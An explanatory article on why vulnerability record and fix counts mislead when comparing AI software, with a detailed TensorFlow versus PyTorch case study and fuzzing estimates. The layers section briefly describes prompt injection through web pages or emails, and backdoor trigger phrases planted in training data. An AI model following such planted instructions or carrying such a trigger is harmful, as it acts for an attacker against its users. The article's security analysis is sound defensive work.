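# Measuring and comparing security vulnerabilities and fixes across AI systems and versions

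## What vulnerability records and fix counts measure

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something a computer system should prevent, such as reading another customer's files or running their own code on a company's server. AI systems have the vulnerabilities of ordinary software and a few of their own. The main public register is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which the US non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Each entry, called a CVE record, has a unique number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the Heartbleed bug. The list is free and easy to search, so people use it to compare products. They count the records for two machine-learning frameworks, or for last year's release and this year's, and take the lower number as a sign of the safer product. Others count the fixes listed in a vendor's release notes and interpret this fix count the same way.

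Counts of vulnerability records and fixes depend on how many flaws exist, but also on who looked for them, what the vendor chose to publish and how somebody divided the findings into entries. These other factors can easily matter more than the number of flaws.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI product combines programs from different makers, so a count of vulnerabilities or fixes means little unless the reader knows which of those programs it covers.

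The GPU driver is the lowest layer, the program an operating system uses to control the graphics processors that do a model's arithmetic. It runs with high privileges, and its typical flaws are memory errors, where code reads or writes outside the memory assigned to it. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine can use such an error to gain administrator access or escape the container that separates one customer's job from another's.

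The framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, sits above the driver and is the library developers use to build and run models. Frameworks contain many numerical operations written in fast, low-level code, and malformed input can crash them or corrupt memory. Frameworks can also have flaws in how they load model files, which allow code hidden in an untrusted file to run when someone opens it.

A model server, such as vLLM or Ollama, keeps a model in memory and answers requests over a network, so its flaws resemble those of a web server. Some servers fail to check who is sending a request. Others allow server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes the server fetch an address that the outsider could not reach directly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group counted 212 vulnerabilities disclosed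 in serving software between January and August 2026, and that nearly a quarter of them came from these two causes.

Next is the application or agent, such as a chat product, a coding assistant, or a workflow in which a model calls tools. Prompt injection causes harm here when an attacker places instructions in a web page or email that the system reads, and the system follows them. If the agent can run code, the attacker can in effect run code too. Half of the more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software that Google's group counted for 2026 affect tools for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow.

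The last layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Users can talk a model out of its safety training, and someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour. These flaws have no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer retrains the model or puts a filter around it. The CVE list includes few of them, and a model that fails against every known attack may have no CVE records. Research papers give a rough idea of the gap. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies et al., USENIX Security 2025) found an average of 7.6 CVE numbers per paper on fuzzing (bombarding a program with malformed input to make it fail) and 0.05 per paper on adversarial machine learning and backdoors.

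### From discovery to database entry

Suppose a researcher finds that a model server writes past the end of a buffer when it decodes a malformed image. At first, the flaw is recorded only in the researcher's notes, and several other people have to act before any count includes it.

The researcher would normally report the bug privately to the server's maintainers, but nothing compels that, and some researchers sell what they find or keep it to themselves. Only a CVE numbering authority can then assign the bug a CVE number. MITRE listed 436 of these authorities in January 2025, many of them vendors covering their own products. If the server's maker is one of them, it decides whether the bug deserves a number, and Schloegel and colleagues point out that a vendor may prefer to look secure. If no authority covers the server, the researcher can go to an authority of last resort, such as MITRE,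 which will usually assign a number with little or no checking. The record is first "reserved", meaning empty. It becomes "published" once the flaw is public, and it can later become "rejected" or be tagged "disputed". In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), the co-founder of one numbering authority says some flaws get their numbers almost at once and others after weeks or months.

Meanwhile, the maintainers write and release a patch, ideally with an advisory, which is their own notice of the flaw. One advisory may cover several CVE records or none. Maintainers can also release a patch without publishing any notice of the flaw.

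The record last reaches the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies every CVE record. Its staff used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to each. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 the US standards institute that runs the database stopped trying to do this for every record (NIST, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the groups that still get both additions: flaws that the US government lists as having been used by attackers, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. The rest stay in the database, labelled "lowest priority". Our buffer overflow could well be among them, and anyone who counts flaws by filtering on the NVD's own product lists would then miss it.

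How many flaws drop out on the way is usually invisible. One programme publishes its figures. Anthropic (2026), the AI company, uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, and on 2 November its dashboard gave these totals for the preceding year:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
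| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE records | 230 |

The stages are not strict subsets of one another, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Those reports may include false alarms. Part of the drop between stages is also due to slow patching and the many recent reports. But Anthropic names human review as the bottleneck, leaves the decision on advisories to maintainers, and notes that some maintainers fixed a flaw without publishing an advisory. The number of CVE records, 230, therefore depends on reviewers' time and maintainers' publishing habits as well as the code, which limits its use for judging these projects.

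The gap looks wider still for the companies to which Anthropic gave early access to its strongest bug-finding model through Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the project found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The entire CVE list gained fewer entries than that, from all sources, in the first ten and a half months of the year. The exact number depends on who is counting, and *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives mid-November tallies of 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU.

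### Fix counts and vulnerability counts

Fix counts measure how many flaws people have found and removed. The number of flaws still in the product can move in the opposite direction. *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by a longtime NVD researcher, illustrates this with a passenger who talks to two aircraft mechanics before choosing a plane. The first describes a 1,000-point checklist and reports that he found no problems. The second brings ten years of records showing every repair, how she found the fault and what the team did to stop it happening again. Most people would rather fly on the second plane, but buyers who choose software because it has fewer recorded fixes are making the opposite choice.

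The plane analogy proves a little less than it seems to, since a plane with ten years of repairs might be a bad plane. It does show that a repair list is evidence about the mechanic as well as the plane, and that a blank list isn't evidence of anything if nobody inspected the plane. If I had to choose, I think the same piece's second comparison, to a mousetrap, holds up better against this objection.

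A fixed vulnerability shows that the system had at least one flaw and that the search for flaws can find them. Users who have installed the update no longer have that vulnerability. If a system has no recorded vulnerabilities, it may have none, or the search may have used the wrong methods.

If one vendor fixed 30 flaws last month and another fixed 12, the first may have worse code or may be better at finding flaws. Telling these apart would require knowing how many flaws each product had to begin with, and the ACM author has yet to see a solid way to estimate that.

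Fix counts can rise sharply without software becoming less secure, and Chrome is a likely example. Google shipped 3,686 security fixes for the desktop browser between January and October 2026, nearly fourteen times the 270 it shipped in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome vulnerabilities in July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026), and technology firms now run their own AI tools over their code. It is far more likely that Google searched harder than that its engineers wrote fourteen times as many flaws. Some of the flaws may be new, but the fix count does not separate them from the old ones.

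Engineers also learn to stop admitting flaws if customers punish every admission. After a developer had spent half an hour studying an old flaw in the Tomcat web server, the ACM author asked him what it would have taken for the team to find it. He answered that someone would have to abandon their task list, persuade colleagues that the problem was real, and then persuade management to pay for a new release. He could not picture that happening at his own company.

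The author would still count reported flaws, but would use the number as a denominator, for instance in the share of a project's flaws that repeat an earlier type. A project with no reports would then get an undefined score instead of the perfect score a raw count would give it.

### Four biases

Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation, who both maintained vulnerability databases, had complained about the same habit a decade earlier. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) follows a flaw through seven steps, from a researcher's choice of target to the database entry, and names four biases that enter along the way.

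Selection bias concerns what people examine and which methods they use. In August 2008, one researcher used a crude but effective technique to search for symlink flaws, in which an attacker plants a file shortcut that a program then follows. This search caused a spike that stood out in ten years of data. Something similar happened on a larger scale in early 2026. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution* (2026) reports that vulnerability reports across GitHub, the code-hosting site, rose fourfold in a quarter while the number of distinct reporters more than doubled. The average number of reports per reporter therefore also rose.

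Databases are also selective, because their staff can read only so many sources. Martin, who blogs as Jericho, kept a monthly tally of the flaws disclosed in 2012. According to *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target*, the tally stood at 8,822 in January 2013, and the CVE list covered 54% of those flaws. Almost eight years later, the tally for 2012 had reached 10,856.

Publication bias concerns which findings become public. Christey and Martin mention a prominent finder of flaws in industrial control systems who stopped publishing them and kept the details as an asset for his new business. For AI, the bigger gap is in hosted services. IT Pro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) cites Google researchers as saying that large cloud providers routinely fix AI-found flaws in production without requesting CVE numbers, which they tend to reserve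 for software that customers run themselves. A hosted chatbot could therefore have as many flaws as a downloadable framework but far fewer CVE records.

Abstraction bias is a term for how people divide flaws into entries. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier, while another may give each flaw its own. The Spectre weakness in processors typically got one CVE number per variant, though repairing it took patches to firmware, operating systems and applications. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard lists a single finding in open62541, a library for industrial communication, with two CVE numbers that have the same description. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, describes researchers who "farm" numbers by requesting a new one for each lightly altered copy of the same hobby program. He counts 48,175 CVE records published in 2025 against 44,146 vulnerabilities in VulnDB,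 the database of the security firm Flashpoint, and concludes that at least 4,000 records don't represent distinct flaws. That estimate is rough because some of the 2025 records are for flaws from earlier years, so the gap reflects late numbering as well as splitting.

Measurement bias covers mistakes about whether a flaw is real and how severe it is. Christey and Martin observe that a vague disclosure often gets the worst possible severity score under CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10. Reviewers and maintainers can also disagree about whether something is a vulnerability at all. The outside firms that review Anthropic's findings confirmed 94.2% of those they examined. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg's project, the file-transfer tool curl, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed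 six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. One project's results do not refute the firms' rate, but that rate includes real bugs that a maintainer will decline to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model, and many reports now bypass the firms.

Counting the records can also introduce errors. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 credited Anthropic researchers with the discovery. By November, VulnCheck had also searched Linux kernel commits and read advisories by hand, and had traced 442 records to Anthropic, nearly double the 230 on the company's own dashboard.

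### A formula for the recorded count

Selection, publication and abstraction each act on one factor of a simple product:

**recorded count = existing flaws × share found × share published × records per flaw**

Take two invented products, with one record per flaw in both. Product A has 200 flaws. Its developers and outside researchers find 10% of them and publish half of what they find:

200 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 1 = 10 records

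Product B has 50 flaws. People find 80% and publish every one:

50 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 1 = 40 records

Product A began with four times as many flaws as product B, although people would usually take A's shorter list of vulnerabilities to mean that it is four times as secure. If both vendors fix every flaw that people find, A still has 180 flaws and B has 10, which leaves attackers eighteen times as many to discover in A.

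The last factor can change the count even if the code stays the same. If A's numbering authority had given each affected function its own number, and each flaw affected three functions, A would have 30 records.

The number of existing flaws is the count divided by the formula's other three factors, which gives 10 / 0.05 = 200 for A and 40 / 0.80 = 50 for B. The ratio of two counts equals the ratio of flaws only when those three factors multiply to the same value for both systems. This is most plausible when the same people searched both systems with the same tools over the same months, under one policy on publishing and numbering. It is unlikely for a hosted assistant and an open-source framework.

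The factors also differ in how easy they are to measure. Records per flaw is the easiest, because one can read the patches and group the records that a single change repaired. A vendor knows what share of its findings it published, but outsiders generally do not. The share of flaws found is hard to measure because the total number of flaws is unknown.

### CVE records in academic papers

The formula assumes that each record describes a real flaw. Schloegel and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They traced all 1,803 CVE numbers that 304 papers at the four leading academic security conferences between 2020 and 2024 claimed as their own results. Four specialists in systems security searched the records, the linked bug reports and the project repositories for the maintainers' response. At least two judged each case independently, and the four settled disagreements by discussion.

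Maintainers had fixed 1,135 of the flaws (63%) and confirmed another 54 (3%). For the remaining 34%, the researchers could find neither a fix nor a confirmation, or the maintainers had objected. The researchers considered 13% of all the CVE records potentially problematic: 161 had too little information, 26 described flaws that an active project had ignored, and 52 were openly opposed by maintainers. The other records in the 34% were not necessarily bogus. Of these, 274 were still reserved, with nothing to inspect, and 101 concerned software that nobody appeared to support any more. Among the reserved records, 175 came from papers published in 2024, where disclosure may have been unfinished.

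In one of the disputes, the maintainers of NumPy, a numerical library that much machine-learning code relies on, complained that a reporter had filed many bogus CVEs and then stopped responding. In other cases, researchers submitted a tool's raw output without explaining how an attacker could use the bug.

Maintainers opposed three of the 505 records issued by numbering authorities that cover their own products. Of the 626 records issued by MITRE, they opposed 36 and ignored 21. But a vendor's list can be short and clean because the vendor declined to number embarrassing flaws, so these figures don't make vendor-issued records the better basis for a count. The study uses maintainers' judgement as its standard and cannot detect such omissions, as its authors acknowledge. They also counted duplicate records as fixed whenever a fix existed, which inflates the 63% figure.

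Even security researchers often misunderstand what a CVE number means. In a survey of 103 reviewers and authors, 54% wrongly believed that somebody must verify a flaw before it can get one.

### Planning patch work

Counts do measure workload quite well. An administrator who has to test and install updates needs to know how many are coming, whatever the reason for the increase. NDTV puts Microsoft's total for 2026 at 4,265 flaws that require customers to install an update, up from 1,209 in 2025. This count suits the purpose because it leaves out repairs on Microsoft's own servers, which make no work for the customer. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports 622 fixes in Microsoft's July release and more than a thousand in November's, which followed an even larger release in October. A team still staffed at 2025 levels can see from these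 figures that it has a staffing problem. The number of separate updates and restarts may be a better guide to workload, since one Chrome release can contain dozens of fixes and takes one installation.

As MITRE intended, CVE numbers give customers, vendors and scanning tools a common identifier for each flaw, and let administrators check whether a particular version contains it.

The total number of vulnerability records is little help in deciding which patch to install first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends looking at evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected machine is, and how much its failure would harm the business. Similarly, Clubic reports that in June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines reachable from the internet.

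## Similar flaws and different CVE counts in TensorFlow and PyTorch

TensorFlow and PyTorch do much the same job, but their CVE counts differ by a factor of about thirty. The tracker page *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* listed 432 records for TensorFlow in June 2026, and another tracker, stack.watch, listed 14 for PyTorch from 2022 to March 2026.

In 2022, a team led from Brown University ran the same bug-finding tool on both frameworks and found a far smaller gap than the one in CVE counts. A quarter of the TensorFlow functions they tested crashed, compared with about one in nine PyTorch functions, and the more dangerous memory errors were, if anything, slightly more common in PyTorch. Most of the difference in CVE records comes from what each project chose to publish and which researchers looked for flaws.

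### Totals and trackers

Neither total is reliable. vuln.today's *Tensorflow* page listed 371 CVE records in September 2026, fewer than the 432 the other tracker had three months earlier. For PyTorch, stack.watch keeps separate pages under two vendor names. The "Linux Foundation Pytorch" page showed no records for 2026, while the "Pytorch Pytorch" page had at least two, from January and March. A third page covers everything by the same vendor, so it also includes flaws in TorchServe, a model server, and torchvision, an image library.

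Cybersecurity Help's *Known vulnerabilities in pytorch PyTorch* also listed 14 entries in April 2026, but at least four of them date from March 2026, so the two sets of 14 can't be the same. The entries are also bulletins, and one bulletin can cover many flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2023) covers 21.

Sorting flaws by the year in their identifiers can make old ones look new. TensorFlow disclosed two denial-of-service bugs in 2022, but OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, lists them as *PYSEC-2026-3158* and *PYSEC-2026-3312*.

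TensorFlow's own list is a better source than any tracker because it includes titles and credits. The list had nine entries at the end of 2019, and TensorFlow added 34 in 2020, 200 in 2021 and 170 in 2022. It then numbered 20 entries for 2023. TensorFlow also ships code from other projects, such as curl and SQLite, whose flaws have separate CVE records.

Much of the jump in 2021 came from researchers at two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Baidu, who are credited in 176 of that year's 200 advisories. Without them, the 2021 count would have been 24 for the same code. Nobody seems to have searched PyTorch on that scale and published the results as CVE records.

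The counts also depend on how TensorFlow divided its findings into advisories. In 2021 it published 15 separate advisories for division-by-zero errors in TensorFlow Lite, its version for phones and small devices, mostly one for each operation. A few months later it covered the same error "in most convolution operators" in one advisory. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who counts entries would think the first batch was a much bigger problem.

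### The two disclosure policies

Many of TensorFlow's advisories describe crashes on malformed input. Fifty-eight of the 170 titles from 2022 name a failed CHECK, a line of code that stops the program if an assumption the programmer made is false. Such a failure doesn't let anyone run code or read data, but if the program is a server, everybody using it loses service.

TensorFlow would probably not publish most of those crashes today. Under the policy in force in June 2026, TensorFlow treats models as programs, so running a stranger's model is the same as running a stranger's code. Several exclusions follow:

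- Memory corruption counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". The project asks reporters to demonstrate an exploit against one of the models that Google's parent company has published.
- A model that brings down a shared server does not count, because operators have other defences, such as rate limits and automatic restarts.
- Flaws in reading input files count only for a short list of formats, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV. Users should open anything else in a sandbox.
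- The TensorFlow server, which lets machines share work, accepts connections from anywhere and runs whatever it receives. The project documents this and tells users to keep the server off untrusted networks.

An older version of the policy already described models as programs, yet the project still published hundreds of crashes. The exclusion for denial of service was in place by May 2024. TensorFlow's list has 433 entries up to the last one for 2023, and the larger of the two tracker totals was 432 in June 2026. Entries and CVE records don't match one to one, but TensorFlow seems to have gained hardly any records since 2023. A narrower policy and fewer researchers hoping for a CVE number seem likelier explanations than the disappearance of hundreds of careless assumptions from the code, though the dates alone can't prove this.

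PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0 in early 2025, starts from the same idea. Its chapter on safe use covers untrusted models, malicious inputs, private training data that leaks out of a model, and the features for training across several machines, and the project does not accept any of these topics as a vulnerability. The multi-machine training features also accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. So in both frameworks, anyone who can reach the relevant network port can run code, and neither project counts that as a flaw.

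PyTorch's policy does describe one restricted way of loading model files as secure, as far as the project knows, so a break in it is a vulnerability even by PyTorch's own standard. Two examples are CVE-2025-32434, which allowed code execution through that loader, and CVE-2026-24747, a memory-corruption flaw in the same loader. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page links to a PyTorch advisory for the second flaw.

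TensorFlow's and PyTorch's policies are now fairly similar. Most of the gap in their CVE counts dates from 2021 and 2022, when TensorFlow published CVEs for a kind of bug that PyTorch treated as routine.

### CVE-2025-2953 and records made by outsiders

A project can't always prevent a CVE record for something it declines to call a vulnerability. In March 2025, VulDB, a private vulnerability database that is also a CVE numbering authority, assigned CVE-2025-2953 to a crash in PyTorch 2.6.0. The crash is in a function for max pooling, which shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping the largest value in each region. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail*, an attacker needs local access and can cause a denial of service. VulDB rated its severity 4.8 out of 10. The record is tagged "disputed". According to its description, the flaw's existence is still in doubt, and PyTorch's policy warns against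 unknown models.

TensorFlow's 2022 list contains an entry called "CHECK fail in MaxPool", which is also a crash in max pooling. TensorFlow published the entry itself and did not dispute it. Counting both records equally would treat a flaw that TensorFlow acknowledged the same as one that PyTorch disputed. If disputed records were excluded, only TensorFlow's crash would be counted.

Disputed records also spread into vendors' advisories. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened software packages, lists the same CVE in *CGA-7g5x-59ff-38q2* (2025) and, about a week later, in *CGA-42h9-pcw6-77f2* (2025). Both advisories rate the effect on availability as high, whereas VulDB had rated it low.

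Outsiders also created some of PyTorch's other records. On 7 March 2026, a VulDB user submitted *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, about a risky fallback in how PyTorch loads a newer type of model file. VulDB reviewed it two weeks later, and CVE-2026-4538 was public the next day. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* page, the project had received the report through a proposed code change and had not yet reacted. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-209* (2025) and *PYSEC-2025-208* (2025) describe PyTorch crashes that occur when someone compiles a model that combines particular operations. PyTorch's policy appears to exclude both, because whoever picks the operations is writing the program, but each has a severity score of 7.5.

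PyTorch's small total therefore includes both flaws the project acknowledges and flaws it would not count, and it omits any that nobody reported to a CVE numbering authority.

### One fuzzer on both frameworks

Comparing the code instead of the policies requires searching both frameworks in the same way. Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022) came close in *IvySyn*, where they built a fuzzer of that name and ran it on TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11. These versions are old, so the results are historical, but few other comparisons hold the search effort so nearly constant.

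The unit of the study is the kernel, which here means the C++ code that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). IvySyn puts a wrapper around each kernel and runs the framework's own test suite. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, IvySyn calls that kernel repeatedly with unusual arguments of the correct type, such as tensors with a dimension of size zero, empty lists, or very large or negative numbers. It tests each kernel for up to 20 minutes.

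If the process crashes, IvySyn saves the arguments and tries to write a short Python program that causes the same crash through a function any developer can call. The team calls this program a proof of vulnerability. It shows that a Python programmer can crash the framework, but not whether an outsider could do so through a deployed product.

The crashes were of three kinds: deliberate aborts, where a CHECK or something similar stopped the program; arithmetic errors, such as division by zero; and segfaults, where the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to access. Segfaults vary in severity, so the team examined them with a memory checker. Many just follow a null pointer, an empty address, and crash the program. In others, the code reads or writes at an address that an attacker may be able to influence, which can lead to stolen data or a takeover.

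| Result | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels tested | 412 | 747 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 (25%) | 81 (11%) |
| Working demonstrations | 86 (21%) | 49 (6.6%) |
| Demonstrations without deliberate aborts | 30 (7.3%) | 49 (6.6%) |
| Segfaults that read or write beyond a null pointer | 8 (1.9%) | 19 (2.5%) |

The percentages are shares of the kernels tested. TensorFlow's crash rate is more than twice PyTorch's, and its demonstration rate is three times PyTorch's. The gap in demonstrations comes almost entirely from deliberate aborts, which make up 56 of TensorFlow's 86 demonstrations and none of PyTorch's, because PyTorch's developers don't use that kind of stop. Without the aborts, PyTorch has more demonstrations, and the rates are almost equal. PyTorch also has more of the dangerous memory errors and a higher rate of them (2.5% against 1.9%). Its figure may be too low, because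 four of its 33 segfaults were in GPU code, which the memory checker couldn't analyse. With so few cases, though, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

Which row should count depends on the use. For a company that runs a shared server and fears outages, the second or third row is the right one, because an abort is as bad as any other crash. For a company that fears a break-in, aborts matter little and may even be a good sign, since a program that stops at a bad value doesn't go on to write it somewhere harmful.

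The comparison isn't perfectly even. Christou and colleagues chose strange arguments by studying about 240 TensorFlow CVE records along with PyTorch bug reports, and they acknowledge that their choices may favour the bugs of these two frameworks. They don't discuss a bias towards TensorFlow in particular, but it seems quite possible, since TensorFlow's openness had supplied so many examples. IvySyn tested 62% of TensorFlow's kernels and 45% of the functions PyTorch declares, though many of the omitted PyTorch functions were duplicates. The study also counts at most one crash per kernel, so its totals don't distinguish a kernel with five flaws from a kernel with one.

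### Where the 39 CVE numbers went

Developers of the two frameworks fixed 61 previously unknown flaws after the team reported them, and 39 of the flaws got CVE numbers. The paper doesn't split the 39 by framework, but all of them seem to be for flaws in TensorFlow.

Twenty-two of the 39 CVE numbers were for aborts, which PyTorch never produced, so those certainly belong to TensorFlow. The other 17 appear to as well, because TensorFlow's list credits the Brown lab by name in exactly 39 advisories between numbers 61 and 118 of 2022 (three more followed later that year). Also, 34 of PyTorch's 49 demonstrations came from kinds of argument, such as zero values and lists of extreme numbers, that led to no CVE numbers.

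The paper's appendix describes three of the flaws in detail. In TensorFlow's DeleteSessionTensor, a caller could make the program abort by passing a tensor of the wrong shape. In TensorFlow's EditDistance, the code checked that a position was not too large but did not check that it was not negative, so an attacker could write outside the intended memory. In PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim`, the caller chooses an eight-byte value and where the program writes it, and the program checks neither. The PyTorch flaw is far worse than the abort in DeleteSessionTensor, but the appendix describes only the two TensorFlow flaws as having CVE numbers.

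The difference in CVE counts may come partly from how the flaws were reported. The team followed each project's reporting guidelines. Based on their references, this led them to the page on reporting vulnerabilities for TensorFlow and the ordinary public bug form for PyTorch. A report filed as a bug will normally end as a bug fix, without anyone having to decide against a CVE record.

### Flaws per unit of code

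Large programs have more room for flaws, so a common correction is to divide the flaw count by the size of the code, which gives a density. The Communications of the ACM piece on fix counts mentions the usual version, flaws per line of source code, and recommends denominators that are neutral between projects. Kernels are a handy unit for frameworks because they correspond roughly to the operations a user can run.

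Dividing CVE counts by the number of kernels does not make them a fair comparison. In the IvySyn study, TensorFlow had 669 kernels and PyTorch declared 1,669. Dividing the tracker totals by these numbers gives 0.65 records per kernel for TensorFlow and 0.008 for PyTorch, a ratio of 77 to one, which is more than double the ratio between the totals themselves. These figures are rough because the totals are four years newer than the kernel counts and some records concern other parts of the code. Size was not the main problem, and adjusting for it does not correct for differences in how people search for and publish vulnerabilities.

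IvySyn's densities are more useful because it searched both frameworks in nearly the same way. TensorFlow had 2.3 times PyTorch's rate of crashes and about three quarters of its rate of dangerous memory errors. A kernel is still only a rough unit, because one TensorFlow kernel may do work that PyTorch spreads over several functions. That would raise TensorFlow's rate without making it less secure.

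Vulnerabilities can also be compared by counting fixes in the code instead of advisories. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the change history of seven libraries up to September 2021 for security-related words. They read the matching changes by hand and judged that 250 of 1,197 in TensorFlow and 75 of 563 in PyTorch fixed vulnerabilities. The ratio of TensorFlow to PyTorch fixes, 3.3 to one, is much closer to the ratio of IvySyn's crash rates than to that of the CVE totals.

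Their breakdown also supports the idea that the two frameworks have similar flaws. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, accounts for 63 of TensorFlow's 250 fixes and 18 of PyTorch's 75, about a quarter of each.

The results still depend partly on each project's policy. The researchers accepted any change that mentioned a CVE number, which raises the count for the project that requests more numbers. Developers who think of a crash as a security matter are also more likely to use security words when they describe the fix. Some of the categories, such as insufficient numerical precision, are questionable as vulnerabilities. So 3.3 is probably too high, but it's hard to say by how much.

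### Estimating what nobody found

All these figures describe only flaws that somebody found. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, offers a partial way to estimate the rest. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably took about half of the fish.

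The results of two bug-finding tools can serve as the two catches. Christou and colleagues compared IvySyn with DocTer, an older tool that needs experts to describe which arguments are valid. They ran both tools ten times on the kernels for which DocTer's existing descriptions still worked, 125 in TensorFlow and 105 in PyTorch. In TensorFlow, IvySyn produced 19 demonstrations and DocTer 16, with 9 in common. In PyTorch, IvySyn produced 14 and DocTer 9, with 5 in common.

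DocTer's 16 TensorFlow finds include 9 that IvySyn also made, so IvySyn's success rate on them was 9/16, or 56%. If that rate holds for all the flaws, the 19 that IvySyn found are 56% of about 34. Chapman's formula is the same idea with a correction for small samples:

**estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each tool found, and m is the number both found.

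TensorFlow: 20 × 17 / 10 − 1 = 33, or 0.26 per kernel

PyTorch: 15 × 10 / 6 − 1 = 24, or 0.23 per kernel

Together the tools found 26 distinct flaws in TensorFlow and 18 in PyTorch. The estimate adds seven for TensorFlow and six for PyTorch that neither tool found. The standard error is about 4.6 flaws for each framework. The difference between 0.26 and 0.23 is well within that error, so on this evidence the frameworks are about equal.

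The formula assumes that the tools find flaws independently, so that IvySyn is no more likely to find a flaw DocTer found than any other flaw. This is almost certainly false, because both tools work by feeding odd arguments to functions and so will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If a framework had 20 easy flaws that both tools always find and 20 hard ones that neither ever finds, both tools would report the same 20, and the formula would give a total of 20 instead of 40.

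The estimate can also be too high, because differences between the fuzzers shrink the overlap. DocTer varies some settings that IvySyn can't vary, and it fills tensors with random values where IvySyn repeats a single value. For most pairs of fuzzers, I expect shared blind spots to matter more, which would make the estimate closer to a minimum.

The same paper includes an example of the shared blind spot. The team also ran Google's fuzzer Atheris and built a stronger version of it that used IvySyn's information about argument types. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes and the stronger Atheris found 64, with 61 in common. From these counts, Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 84. But the plain version of Atheris, which sometimes passes an argument of the wrong type, found four crashes that neither of the others could trigger, bringing the known total to 87, more than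 the formula's estimate.

The two frameworks are also no longer tied in that second comparison. For PyTorch, it covers 283 kernels, with 25 and 18 crashes and 13 in common, which gives an estimate of about 34. The densities are then 0.27 for TensorFlow and 0.12 for PyTorch. Neither sample of kernels was random, because each contained only those that suited the tools, so there is no good reason to prefer one result and extend it to the whole framework.

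These estimates also include aborts. If aborts made up the same share of the 33 TensorFlow flaws as of its demonstrations overall, only about 11 or 12 of the 33 would be other kinds of flaws. That is roughly 0.09 per kernel, well below PyTorch's 0.23. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't sort this sample by type of crash, but it shows how little can be concluded from the tie. None of the estimates cover flaws that this kind of fuzzer doesn't test for, such as code hidden in a model file.

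### Type recidivism

The ACM author's alternative to raw counts is type recidivism, the share of a project's reported flaws that repeat an earlier type. A low score is supposed to mean that the team learns from each flaw, removes its causes, and finds new kinds of problems in its searches.

TensorFlow scores very poorly. The 433 titles on its list fall into roughly two dozen types, such as out-of-bounds reads, null pointers, division by zero and failed CHECKs. If only the first title of each type counts as new, about 409 of the 433 are repeats, or 94%. With 40 narrower types, the share would still be 91%.

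A weakness of the score is that it rises as the list of reports gets longer. Over a project's whole history, it equals one minus the number of flaw types divided by the number of reports, and software has a limited number of common flaw types. TensorFlow's nine oldest entries contain three clear repeats, a score of 33%. The rise from 33% to 94% need not mean that the team stopped learning, because any project that published 433 flaws would score near the top of the scale.

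Suppose PyTorch's 14 records cover seven types, which would give it a score of 50%. If it had also published IvySyn's 49 demonstrations, which fall into about four kinds, its score would have risen to 83% even if all four were new to the project. The code would be the same, and users would know more about it. The metric was meant to avoid penalizing projects for disclosing flaws, but when used to compare projects, it penalizes disclosure almost as much as a raw count does.

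Which flaws count as repeats also depends on the labels used. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* files one failed CHECK under "Reachable Assertion" and another under "Improper Input Validation", a label it also uses for some segfaults. Grouping flaws by these labels would produce different repeats than grouping them by TensorFlow's advisory titles.

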